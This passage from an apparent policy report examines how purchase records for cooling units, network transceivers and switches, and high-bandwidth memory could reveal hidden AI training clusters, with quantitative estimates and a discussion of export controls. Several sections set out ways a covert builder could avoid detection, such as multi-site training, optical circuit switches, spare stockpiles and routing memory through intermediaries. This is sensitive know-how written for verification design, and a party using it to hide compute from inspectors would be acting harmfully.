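A permit for Google's Omaha site listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW at the industry's standard rates. The model's estimate was 210.5 MW. Elsewhere, Epoch AI found that the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of values based on other evidence, such as chip counts. Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same data, so errors at new sites could be larger. Further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80% of estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

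Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes much bigger errors. Epoch AI once took air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an impossible estimate of 1.5 GW. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside.

A purchase order would remove much of this guesswork, because it normally lists the equipment's model and rated capacity. Suppose a verifier finds an order for 76 air-cooled chillers rated at 1.65 MW each, which together can remove 125 MW of heat. With a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2, they could support 105 to 125 MW of IT power. That would run 75,000 to 90,000 H100s at full rated power, or GB200 chips equivalent to about 120,000 to 145,000 H100s. The chip generation therefore affects the estimate of computing capacity more than any remaining error in the cooling estimate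 does.

The verifier would have to allow for operating conditions, since a chiller removes less heat on a hot day. *From Tokens to Burgers* (Bontigui and Patel, 2026) counts about 265 outdoor units for 400 MW of IT power at Colossus 2, or 1.5 MW each. This is close to the 1.65 MW per chiller that Epoch AI's estimate implies for the site. Spare chillers could distort the result more. Bizety suggests 25 to 35 chillers of 2,000 to 4,000 tons each for 100 MW of IT power. Even the smallest such order, 25 chillers of 2,000 tons, could remove 176 MW of heat.

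CDUs give a more direct measure of computing power because they serve only the racks. Trane Technologies' *CDU-1MW Coolant Distribution Unit* (2026) lists a capacity of 1,350 kW. The 556 GB200 racks would release about 64 MW of heat into their coolant, so they would need 48 of these units, plus spares.

### Which cooling orders would give useful warning

The ratings below use the same five tests as for transformers and assume that the builder already has complete servers.

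| Item | Few suppliers | Long warning | Specific to AI | Hard to avoid | Visible from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold plates | Partly | No | Yes | No, but usually already in the server | If imported |
| Quick-disconnect couplings | Partly | No | Partly | Only with liquid cooling | If imported |
| CDUs | Partly | Probably not | Mostly | Only with liquid cooling | If imported |
| Large water-cooled chillers | Partly | Partly | No | No | If imported |
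| Air-cooled chillers, dry coolers and towers | No | Partly | No | Partly | If imported |

Coolant distribution units (CDUs) are the most promising equipment to track. A large order from a company with no known data center would be hard to explain, and the supplier is likely to know what the units will cool. Schulz and Ye (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System*, say that the customer, the equipment makers and the data center operator must agree on temperature, pressure and flow.

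It is less clear whether a builder could make its own CDUs. Zhou emphasizes that it is hard to control flow to within 2% and to shut off a leak in milliseconds, but Ontiveros and colleagues call a CDU a simple system of pumps, a heat exchanger and electronics. A state with a competent engineering industry could probably build a usable one from parts that dairies and shipyards also buy, though the state would risk damaging scarce chips.

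Chillers are easier to avoid, and newer hardware needs them less. According to longform.social, Vera Rubin accepts coolant at 45°C, which is warm enough for dry coolers to replace chillers. Even air-cooled servers can run without chillers in the right climate. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, Microsoft's standard 48 MW building draws in outside air, humidifies it when necessary and blows it out again. A builder who copied that design would mostly need fans and filters.

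Total sales of coolant distribution units (CDUs) would not reveal a single hidden cluster, because its units could pass as spares. Dell'Oro Group's *Nearly 200 GW of Data Center Capacity to Be Added Through 2030* (2026) implies about 40 GW of new capacity a year. If half of that used liquid cooling and operators bought one spare CDU for every five in use, the spares bought in a year could cool about 4 GW, over 60 times what the reference cluster would need if it used GB200s. A verifier would have to record each CDU's serial number at the factory and check that the unit had reached a declared site.

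## Supply data on network switches and optical transceivers

Training one large model on 100,000 accelerators normally takes a fast network that connects all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls high-bandwidth communication between accelerators a key requirement for training state-of-the-art AI, which makes it a useful point for verification. Such a network uses hundreds of thousands of optical transceivers, and the fastest ones go mostly to AI data centers. Purchases of these transceivers are more specific evidence of an AI data center than purchases of transformers or chillers, but they give much less warning because some buyers can get the transceivers within weeks.

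### Why training needs a fast network

A large model doesn't fit in one accelerator's memory. Patel and Nishball estimate that a model with 1.8 trillion parameters can take up 10.8 terabytes, including the extra values stored to update the parameters. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model would fill at least 135 of them.

Engineers usually combine three ways of dividing the work of training a model. Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the model among a few accelerators, often eight, which combine their results several times per layer. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to different servers, each of which passes its results to the next. Data parallelism runs many copies of the model on different data, then adds up the changes that each copy computes. Data parallelism moves the least data of the three, but all the copies normally wait for the total before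 starting the next step, so one slow link can delay the whole cluster.

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, so engineers keep it inside a server or rack. NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* gives a total bandwidth of 130 terabytes per second for the 72 accelerators in a GB300 rack, or 1.8 terabytes per second each, counting both directions. A network port that carries 800 gigabits per second each way provides 0.2 terabytes per second when counted the same way, a ninth as much.

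Complete racks come with their internal links, but buyers must order the links between racks separately. The transceivers for these links are named for their speed, so an 800G module carries 800 gigabits per second and a 1.6T module carries twice that. Patel and Nishball put the reach of the cheapest type, multimode, at about 50 meters. Single-mode modules reach 500 meters to 2 kilometers and can cost 2.5 times as much. Coherent modules reach farther, at more than ten times the price.

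### How many switches and links a cluster needs

Large AI networks are usually some version of a fat tree, which has several tiers of switches. In a full fat tree, the total bandwidth is the same at every tier, so any accelerator can send data to any other at full speed.

Suppose that every switch has k ports. In a two-tier network, each switch in the bottom tier (a leaf) connects half its ports to accelerators and half to the switches above (spines). Each spine has one port for each leaf, so there can be at most k leaves:

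two tiers: k leaves × k/2 accelerators per leaf = k²/2 accelerators

In a three-tier network, the spines also use half their ports for links upward. A group of k/2 leaves can then serve k²/4 accelerators, and each switch in the top tier has one port for each of k groups:

three tiers: k groups × k²/4 accelerators per group = k³/4 accelerators

| Ports per switch | Two tiers | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|
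| 64 | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| 128 | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 144 | 10,368 | 746,496 |

A full-bandwidth network for N accelerators, built from switches with k ports each, needs 3N/k switches with two tiers, 5N/k with three and 7N/k with four. Each tier adds one link per accelerator, and each optical link needs a transceiver at both ends.

Published designs fit these formulas well. Cisco connects about 8,000 accelerators with 128 leaves and 64 spines, exactly what the two-tier formula gives for 128-port switches. IP Infusion connects 1,024 accelerators with 32 leaves and 16 spines, which also matches the formula exactly for 64-port switches.

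The 8,192-accelerator layout that Teague and colleagues cite comes from DriveNets' *Building an 8K GPU Cluster with High-Performance Ethernet Connectivity* (2024). It has 256 leaves and 36 spines, or 292 switches, about 50% more than the 192 the formula predicts. DriveNets connects only 32 accelerators to each leaf but uses spines with 256 ports. Each leaf has 36 links to the spines, four more than its accelerators need, to allow for failures and control traffic. That makes 9,216 links between leaves and spines, compared with 8,192 in the formula, so the total number of links, including those to accelerators, is only 6% higher. A verifier estimating a cluster's size from its network orders would therefore do better to count transceivers than switches.

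### The network for the reference cluster

xAI's first 100,000-accelerator cluster used Nvidia's SN5600 switch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet to enable the world's largest AI supercomputer*. This switch has 128 ports at 400 gigabits per second, the speed of an H100's network link. With such switches, the reference cluster would need three tiers, about 3,900 switches and 300,000 links.

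If all those links were optical, they would have 600,000 ends, but the cluster would need 350,000 modules because one 800G module can serve two 400G links. The accelerators would use 100,000 modules serving one link each, and the switches would use 250,000 serving two each. If copper cables connected the accelerators to the leaf switches, the cluster would need only 200,000 modules, all of them 800G. These counts exclude the separate network for stored data and outside traffic.

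A builder who could get only 64-port switches would need a fourth tier. The order would grow to about 10,900 switches and, if every link were optical, 450,000 modules.

Newer chips reduce a cluster's network order by less than they reduce the power it needs. If each chip equals 2.5 H100s, 40,000 would match the reference cluster, but the latest chips have 800-gigabit links. If copper cables connected them to the leaf switches, they would need 160,000 800G modules, 20% fewer than the H100s would. The GB200s at Colossus 2 used about 40% less power than H100s of the same total capacity. As chips improve, network orders should therefore remain useful evidence for longer than power orders.

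The reference cluster's 200,000 modules would still be too small a share of world sales to change the total noticeably. TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025) predicted that manufacturers would ship nearly 63 million modules of 800G or faster in 2026, up from 24 million in 2025. The cluster's modules would be 0.3% of the 2026 total, a much larger share than its transformers would be of the transformer market.

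### Who makes the equipment

Patel and Nishball describe two main ways to buy switches. A customer can buy Nvidia's switches, but then it usually has to buy Nvidia's expensive transceivers too, because others may not work. Or it can have a manufacturer such as Celestica build switches around Broadcom chips and use transceivers from any company. The second way is cheaper but takes more engineering. It also divides the order among several suppliers, so perhaps none of them can tell how large the network is.

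The next table combines several accounts of the supply chain. Cignal AI (2026) ranks the module makers by 2025 revenue, and Converge Digest ranks suppliers of long-distance equipment. *从光模块到光传输，AI竞赛为何离不开中国供应链？* (李, 2026) describes how Chinese and foreign companies divide the work.

| Product | Main suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Switch chips | Broadcom, Nvidia, Cisco | Huawei and Centec design their own |
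| Finished transceivers | InnoLight, Eoptolink, Coherent | Leads |
| Signal-processing chips inside transceivers | Marvell, Broadcom | Relies mainly on US companies |
| High-end lasers | Lumentum, Coherent | Relies mainly on foreign companies |
| Indium phosphide wafers for lasers | Sumitomo Electric, AXT, JX | A major producer, partly through AXT's Beijing factory |
| Long-distance optical equipment | Huawei, Ciena, Nokia, ZTE, Cisco | Largely supplies itself |

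China has a large lead in finished transceivers. Counterpoint Research's *Hidden China risks are emerging in America’s multibillion-dollar AI data center boom* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies supply about two-thirds of the world's data center transceivers by number. A Counterpoint analyst doubts that Western competitors could replace the output of InnoLight and Eoptolink within one to two years. *From optical modules to chips* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published by Global Times, says InnoLight had over 40% of the 800G market in 2025 and perhaps 50 to 70% of the much smaller 1.6T market.

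If InnoLight kept a 40% share in 2026, it would make the reference cluster's 200,000 modules in about three days. TrendForce's estimates of the market's value and shipments imply an average price of roughly $400 per module, so the order would cost about $80 million. DIGITIMES's *Zhongji InnoLight revenue and profit more than double in 3Q26* (2026) reports revenue of $4.17 billion for a single quarter, and the order would be about 2% of that.

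As with transformers, a sale inside China would leave no foreign customs record. Buyers in most other countries would probably have to import the modules, so customs records might show the purchases. Chinese companies would then hold many of the sales records, and a verifier would need China's cooperation to see them.

Foreign parts inside Chinese modules are weaker evidence. Marvell and Broadcom know how many signal-processing chips they sell to InnoLight but not which data center gets each finished module. Some newer modules are also built without the signal processor to save power. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturers are moving toward this design, so even a complete count of the chips would miss a growing share of modules.

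### The laser shortage

Lasers are the scarcest part of a fast transceiver. The main type, the electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), combines a laser with a tiny shutter that switches its light on and off billions of times per second. Manufacturers make it from indium phosphide, a brittle crystal that is hard to produce in large wafers.

TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026) calls Lumentum the leading supplier of indium phosphide lasers and estimates that demand exceeded its capacity by about 30% in 2025. In October 2026, Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said the company had sold all its output until early 2029, according to 张 in *Lumentum CEO：公司光学器件售罄至2029年，部分产品需求缺口达70%*. Six months earlier, Hurlston had expected to sell out only until 2028. Lumentum can't meet about 70% of near-term demand for some products, and Hurlston said new production capacity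 takes three to five years to build.

Estimates of the shortage vary widely. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* puts demand for fast data center optics about 30% above supply. 李 cites industry figures that put 2026 demand for indium phosphide wafers at 2.6 to 3 million and effective capacity at 750,000. The wafer gap is hard to reconcile with the rapid growth in transceiver shipments. Customers may have ordered the same supplies from several companies, or the figures may count wafers of different sizes.

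Laser sales would give little direct warning of a hidden cluster, even though lasers have few suppliers and long waits. Lumentum sells lasers to module makers, often long before anyone decides where the finished modules will go. Nvidia has reserved much of the EML capacity and invested $2 billion in each of Lumentum and Coherent. A builder who can get modules from an established customer's stock doesn't have to wait for new lasers.

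Some transceivers don't use EMLs. Silicon photonics modules use simpler indium phosphide lasers and do the switching on a silicon chip. Multimode modules use gallium arsenide lasers, so they avoid the indium phosphide shortage, but they reach only 50 meters. That would be too short for many links in a hall with 6,250 air-cooled racks of H100s, which would cover an area about 125 meters square. The 556 GB200 racks would fit into a square less than 40 meters wide, where multimode modules could handle most of the links.

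### How much warning an order would give

Global Times reports that Chinese manufacturers have cut delivery times for transceivers from 12 weeks to eight or fewer, and that export orders already extend into 2028. The eight-week figure therefore probably applies to customers who have reserved production capacity, and a new customer without influence could wait much longer.

Suppose a builder receives the modules eight weeks after ordering them and needs another eight weeks to install and test the network. A verifier who learns of the order after four weeks would have 12 weeks of warning before the network is ready. That may be enough time to request an inspection but not to negotiate a disputed one.

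Reservations could give a verifier earlier warning. 李 reports that telecom operators, internet companies and large computing centers increasingly commit to supplies one to two years ahead instead of buying for each project. If the builder in the example reserved the modules a year before delivery, and the verifier again learned of it four weeks later, the warning would be 56 weeks. But cloud companies also make large reservations before they know which building will get the modules, as they do with turbines. A state that controls a module maker would not need to reserve them.

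### Who else buys fast transceivers

AI clusters account for most spending on fast optics. TrendForce values the 2026 market for AI transceivers at $26 billion. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog gives $39 billion for all optical transceivers and related hardware, which suggests that AI accounts for about two-thirds of the market. This share is rough because the two estimates use different definitions. AI's share should be higher for 800G and 1.6T modules alone, because older and slower networks make up much of the non-AI demand.

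Telecom operators are the other large buyers of fast optics, but they mostly buy coherent modules for long distances. In an earlier report, Cignal AI (2026) expected plug-in coherent modules to carry over 60% of telecom bandwidth by 2026. China Mobile and China Telecom also buy 400G and 800G long-distance equipment through large central tenders. A verifier can usually tell these purchases from the short-reach modules inside an AI cluster if the invoice names the exact product, but not if it lists only "800G optical transceivers".

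Ordinary cloud data centers are harder to rule out, since they use short-reach modules too. Cignal AI counted over 42 million modules of 400G or faster in 2025, split between 400G and 800G. Cloud companies use both speeds to connect their general-purpose servers. An order for 200,000 short-reach 800G modules would be very suspicious if it came from a company with no known cloud business, but would be weak evidence by itself if it came from a large cloud company.

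The purchase pattern could in principle help distinguish training from inference, which is the use of a finished model to answer requests. Inference needs fast links among the accelerators that hold one copy of the model, but far less bandwidth between copies. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the links out of each group of 128 chips to speeds that are enough for inference but not for training. A site built only for inference could therefore omit most of the upper tiers of switches. If copper cables connect the servers to the leaf switches, a full three-tier network needs two 800G modules per H100, while an inference site could need far fewer than one.

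Few transceiver modules per accelerator would be fairly good evidence that a site wasn't built for large training runs. Having many modules wouldn't show that it was, because a company may build a full network so that it can use the same accelerators for training or other work. The comparison also requires the number of accelerators, which a verifier is unlikely to know for a hidden site.

Without that number, the verifier could only roughly estimate the size of the cluster from the number of modules. An order for 200,000 modules could supply about 57,000 H100s if every link were optical, or 175,000 if the links to the leaf switches were copper and the top tier were slower.

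### Ways to buy fewer transceivers

The next table shows how different designs would change the order for the reference cluster. All the module counts are calculated for 100,000 H100s, and the first row is the starting point for the second and third.

| Design | Modules | Known cost or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Copper between accelerators and leaves | 200,000 | Cheaper than optics |
| Top tier with one-seventh of the bandwidth | 114,000 | Meta used this ratio in clusters of up to 32,000 accelerators |
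| All links above the leaves at half speed | 100,000 | Training steps 20% longer, if communication takes a fifth of each step |
| Optical circuit switches only | 100,000 | Little or no slowdown for most models in simulation |
| Co-packaged optics | Few or none at the switches | Large-scale use expected from 2028 |
| Twenty sites of 5,000 | 100,000, plus links between sites | Depends on how often the sites exchange updates |

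Copper cables are an easy choice because they also use less power and fail less often than optical transceivers. Patel and Nishball report that one type of Nvidia switch draws 747 W with copper cables and up to 1,500 W with multimode transceivers. Copper works only when the leaf switch is within about 3 meters of its accelerators, so it can replace optics only in the bottom tier of links. That tier has a third of the links in a three-tier network and a quarter in a four-tier one.

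Builders can save more by giving the top tier less bandwidth. They then divide the cluster into islands with full internal bandwidth and run data parallelism between islands, because it needs the least communication. Commercial developers already build this way to save money, so a covert builder would give up little by doing the same.

Slower links throughout would lengthen training more. If communication takes 20% of each training step and no computation happens during it, halving the link speed makes the step 20% longer. Software can avoid some of that delay by computing and communicating at the same time. Ordinary Ethernet switches, which attract less attention than switches designed for AI, would also slow the network. NVIDIA, which sells a competing product, says that standard Ethernet would deliver only about 60% of its rated throughput because data flows collide. In the same example,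 that loss would lengthen each step by about 13%.

Optical circuit switches redirect light from one fiber to another without converting it to an electrical signal, so they need no transceivers of their own. They can't route individual data packets, but training follows a predictable pattern, so the network can change its connections between phases. Google already uses such switches to connect racks of its own AI chips. *ACOS* (Amir, Krebs and colleagues, 2026) simulated networks built entirely from small, cheap optical switches. For five of the six models tested, training was about as fast as with an ideal conventional network. The hardware cost 27% less for about 4,000 accelerators and 19% less for about 32,000.

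This design would worry a verifier because it eliminates the 3,900 large switches and leaves just one transceiver per accelerator. The replacement switches are standard commercial parts. But the results come from simulation, and the largest network simulated was a third of the size of the reference cluster. A covert builder would also have to develop reliable control software.

Co-packaged optics would move the evidence to a different supplier, because the parts that convert electricity to light sit beside the switch chip and the customer buys a switch with the optics already inside. Lumentum expects demand for the necessary lasers to rise in the second half of 2027 and leading customers to deploy the technology at scale in 2028, according to 鲍, in *Lumentum电话会：CEO称“超大功率激光器需求正远超产能”，“NPO机会完全是增量”*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026) reports that one customer for this or a closely related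 technology has committed to buy more than $5 billion of parts. A verifier who tracked only plug-in modules would miss these networks, but might find them more easily by tracking switches, because fewer companies are likely to make switches with built-in optics.

### Training across several sites

Training across several sites would roughly halve the network purchase, even if the builder made no attempt to hide it. In Scher and Thiergart's example of twenty sites with 5,000 accelerators each, every site would be below the 8,192-accelerator limit for a two-tier network, so it wouldn't need a third tier of switches. With copper cables to the leaf switches, the twenty sites would need about 100,000 optical modules and 2,350 switches in total, compared with 200,000 and 3,900 for a single site.

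The links between sites could add surprisingly few optical modules. For the model with 1.8 trillion parameters, the proposed changes would total 3.6 terabytes at two bytes each. If the twenty sites pass their changes around a ring, each site has to send about 6.8 terabytes per exchange. One exchange every two seconds would require about 35 outgoing 800G links per site, or about 1,400 modules for the whole ring. One exchange every 100 steps would require only one link per site, or 40 modules in total.

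If the sites exchange updates less often, the copies of the model diverge and learn less from each step. A builder would also have to buy or lease fiber between the twenty sites and keep them all working at the same pace.

Legitimate developers are now buying the same equipment. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros argued in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (2024) that limits on power, permits and construction were pushing developers to train across several data centers. DIGITIMES's *AI基礎建設邁向Scale Across 相干光供應鏈需求快速升溫* (2026) describes clusters spread over buildings 2 to 40 kilometers apart and connected by coherent modules. Converge Digest reports that cloud companies' direct purchases of long-distance optical equipment rose about 50% in 2025, and Cignal AI says suppliers are competing for large orders from Meta. An order for 1,400 coherent modules would be unremarkable in this market, whether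 it came from a developer or a telecom operator.

### Which network purchases to track

These ratings use the five tests from earlier sections and assume that the builder already has complete servers.

| Item | Few suppliers | Long warning | Specific to AI | Hard to avoid | Visible from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fast switches | Partly | Probably not | Mostly | Mostly | If imported |
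| Short-reach 800G and 1.6T modules | Partly | Only if reserved | Mostly | Partly | If imported |
| Coherent modules | Partly | Only if reserved | No | Yes, if sites are far apart | If imported |
| High-end lasers | Yes | Yes, but the destination is unknown | Mostly | Partly | If imported |

An agreement could require manufacturers to record the serial number of every fast transceiver and switch. Transceivers already store their serial number and maker's name on a memory chip that the switch can read. Inspectors at declared sites could therefore collect the numbers through the switches, without unplugging anything, and compare them with factory records.

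Failed modules would make those records hard to balance. Patel and Nishball calculate that if each link between an accelerator and its leaf fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 H100s will have a link failure about every 26 minutes, or 20,000 a year. That failure rate is probably too high. Teague and colleagues cite a Meta training run in which 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions of all kinds in 54 days. At the five-year rate, there would have been about 485 interruptions from link failures alone, although Meta may have used more reliable copper cables for many of those links.

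A failure doesn't always lead to a purchase, because technicians can fix some links by reseating the transceiver or cleaning the fiber. If 2 to 10% of the reference cluster's 200,000 modules needed replacing each year, its owner would buy 4,000 to 20,000 a year. These orders could continue for as long as the cluster ran, but a careful builder could avoid them by buying 10% extra at the start for about $8 million. Patel and Nishball put the cost of the servers for such a cluster at more than $4 billion, so the spares would add about 0.2% to that cost.

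A builder could also obtain modules through replacements at declared sites, without a new order. If operators reported 1% of the 63 million modules shipped in 2026 as broken and discarded, those 630,000 modules would be enough for three reference clusters. Inspectors would need to see the broken modules or confirm their destruction. Switches would be easier to account for, because the reference cluster needs only about one for every 50 transceivers.

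## Supply data on high-bandwidth memory

Orders for power, cooling and network equipment can help inspectors find a data center, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes to the company that packages the accelerators. HBM records can therefore show how many accelerators exist but not where they run. They are most useful for revealing a shortfall in declared accelerators. If a country obtained enough HBM for a million accelerators and its declared sites hold 800,000, inspectors know they have to account for the other 200,000.

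### How HBM works and why accelerators use it

Ordinary memory sits on separate chips and exchanges data with the processor through relatively narrow channels on a circuit board. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* explains that HBM makers instead stack several memory dies (single pieces of silicon) and join them with vertical connections called through-silicon vias. A packaging company then mounts the stacks beside the processor on an interposer, usually a layer of silicon with thousands of fine wires. A circuit board can't hold wires that dense, so a data center owner can't buy HBM separately and plug it in.

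Accelerators need this bandwidth because they must reread the model's weights, the numbers set during training, for each step of generating text. Suppose the weights on one accelerator take up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300, which has HBM and can read 8 terabytes per second, could read them about 114 times a second. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which uses cheaper memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, could read them about 23 times a second.

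Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that Nvidia began using HBM in its data center processors in 2016 and still uses GDDR, a cheaper type of memory, in desktop models. They find that the 16-bit computing speed of the data center processors has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth have taken more than three years to double. Memory increasingly limits the processor's performance, so designers of large accelerators are reluctant to give up HBM.

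### Stacks needed for the reference cluster

An H100 with 80 GB of memory has five active stacks of 16 GB each. The next table compares it with newer accelerators, using Epoch AI's performance figures. The 910C's performance is inferred from Epoch AI's production totals.

| Accelerator | H100-equivalents each | Accelerators needed | HBM stacks each | Stacks for the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
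| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 100,000 | 5 | 500,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 2.5 | 40,000 | 8 | 320,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 0.8 | 125,000 | 8 | 1,000,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, 96 GB | About 0.5 | 200,000 | 4 | 800,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026 and use 52% of the world's HBM. At eight stacks each, those accelerators would contain about 47 million stacks, which implies world output of about 91 million. This calculation ignores stacks lost in packaging and assumes that other customers buy stacks of similar size. The reference cluster would use between 0.4% and 1.1% of world output, too little to notice in world sales.

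The reference cluster would be much easier to notice in China's own HBM output. Epoch AI expects Chinese-made HBM to supply only about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, and the cluster would need 200,000 of them. But by 2028 Huawei could make around a million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM, and the cluster would take only a tenth of that year's output.

More efficient accelerators will also need less memory for the same computing power. Epoch AI's median forecast for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra in 2028 is 256 GB of memory and a speed equivalent to nearly ten H100s. A reference cluster of Rubin Ultras would need about 2.7 million GB of HBM, a third of what the same cluster needs with H100s.

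### Supply from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron

SK Hynix took 50% of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

SK Hynix and Micron said in late 2025 that customers had committed to buy their entire 2026 output of HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, reported that supply was still tight at all three companies in June 2026. They expected the supply of DRAM, the type of memory stacked to make HBM, to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by more in 2027. Makers can't easily shift production to HBM, because a silicon wafer yields more than three times as much ordinary memory as HBM.

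The shortage makes a large new buyer conspicuous, because its purchases leave less memory for other customers. Wang and colleagues point out that the shortage also makes the three companies less willing to risk an illegal sale. But the memory would be cheap. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $15 per GB, which it calls very conservative, the HBM for 100,000 H100s would cost about $120 million.

Tracking HBM production would give a verifier several months' warning of a cluster built from new accelerators. Epoch AI assumes that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator, and the builder then has to assemble and install the servers.

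### CXMT and other Chinese makers

China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), has begun to weaken the three companies' control of HBM. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation that brought in most HBM revenue in mid-2026. In October, a person familiar with the plans told Reuters that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. The earlier output may have been the samples CXMT sent to Chinese chip designers.

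Only about 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' sources. One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3, in tests. Samsung was already selling HBM4 by then, so CXMT is at least a generation behind.

Wang and colleagues had reached a similar yield for CXMT's HBM3 by modeling two stages of production. They assumed that 35% of the memory dies work and that 70% of the output survives stacking and packaging, which gives an overall yield of about 25%. They also estimated how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM:

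| Date | Wafers per month for HBM |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 5,000 |
| End of 2026 | 30,000 |
| End of 2027 | 55,000 |
| End of 2028 | 100,000 |

On these figures, CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers would rise from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028. Its share of usable stacks would be smaller because its yield is poor. The figures for 2027 and 2028 also assume that the government will push CXMT to make HBM even though ordinary memory earns more.

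CXMT's filings for its stock market listing provide an unusual check on these estimates. About 99% of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory, which fits the low HBM figure for that year. However, the prospectus doesn't mention HBM, so it offers little evidence about future production.

Other Chinese companies are further behind. Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller memory maker, produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and expects JHICC and Swaysure to have meaningful capacity by 2030.

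### Export controls since December 2024

The US government restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gave exporters until December 31 to comply. The rule covers HBM with a bandwidth above 2 GB per second per square millimeter, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. It also covers HBM that foreign companies make with US technology, so it applies to SK Hynix and Samsung.

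One exception in the rule is a useful model for a verifier, because it makes exporters count stacks. It allows some less advanced HBM, with a bandwidth density below 3.3, to go to China for packaging under these conditions:

- The company that designed the accelerator must buy the HBM directly, without a distributor.
- The exporter must ship the HBM straight to the packaging site.
- Unless the packager's headquarters are in the United States or certain partner countries, it must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who checks that they contain as many stacks as it shipped.
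- If the numbers differ by more than 1%, the exporter must stop related shipments until it resolves the difference, and report the case within 60 days if it can't.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only ten such reports a year. An agreement could apply the same method to all HBM, but it would need a stricter limit. A loss of 1% of the world's 2026 output would be 900,000 stacks, enough for almost two reference clusters of H100s.

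Later changes have concerned finished accelerators. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing proposed sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar products to China case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a product must have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, among other limits, according to Pillsbury. Each H200 contains six HBM stacks and has about the same computing speed as an H100, so 100,000 of them would be enough for the reference cluster. A verifier estimating how many accelerators China has from its HBM supply would have to add these imports, which should at least appear in license records.

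In May 2026 the bureau also clarified that companies headquartered in China need licenses for advanced chips even when they buy through foreign subsidiaries (Quartz, 2026).

### Stockpiles and re-exports

Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the controls took effect, according to Epoch AI. By stack count, that is enough for 26 reference clusters of H100s, but most of the memory was an older generation that newer accelerators can't use. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used much of it in 2025 and will use the rest in 2026. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

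HBM has continued to reach China since then. Wang and colleagues report, from conversations with people in the industry, that some Chinese companies buy it through foreign offices or partner companies in third countries. In other cases, an intermediary puts HBM into a partly assembled product that doesn't legally count as a finished accelerator and ships it to China. Someone there removes the HBM and packages it with a Chinese processor. Reuters' sources say that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

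A verifier who only compared HBM exports to China with Chinese accelerator production would miss these methods. The intermediary's records might still reveal them, because the intermediary would be buying more HBM than its finished accelerators contain.

### Estimating Huawei's output from its HBM

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's accelerator production by working out how much memory it can get from each source. The part of the estimate that covers the old stockpile uses this calculation:

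accelerators still possible = (stockpile × Huawei's share × packaging yield − memory in accelerators already made) ÷ memory per accelerator

The stockpile held 13 million stacks of 16 GB, or 208 million GB. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of it and that 80% of that memory ended up in working accelerators, which leaves 133 million GB. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. Together they contained 97 million GB. The remaining 36 million GB would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs.

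The result is a fairly small difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to the two 80% assumptions. The next table varies each assumption by ten percentage points.

| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 70% packaging yield | 80% packaging yield | 90% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36,000 | 150,000 | 264,000 |
| 80% | 150,000 | 280,000 | 410,000 |
| 90% | 264,000 | 410,000 | 556,000 |

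The lowest and highest values differ by 520,000 accelerators, or about 416,000 H100-equivalents, which is enough for four reference clusters. The gap comes from two assumptions that an outsider can't check closely. A verifier could narrow the range by counting rejected packages at Huawei's suppliers, but only if the suppliers cooperated.

Epoch AI then adds the other sources. The H100-equivalents in the last column divide up its total of 880,000.

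| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
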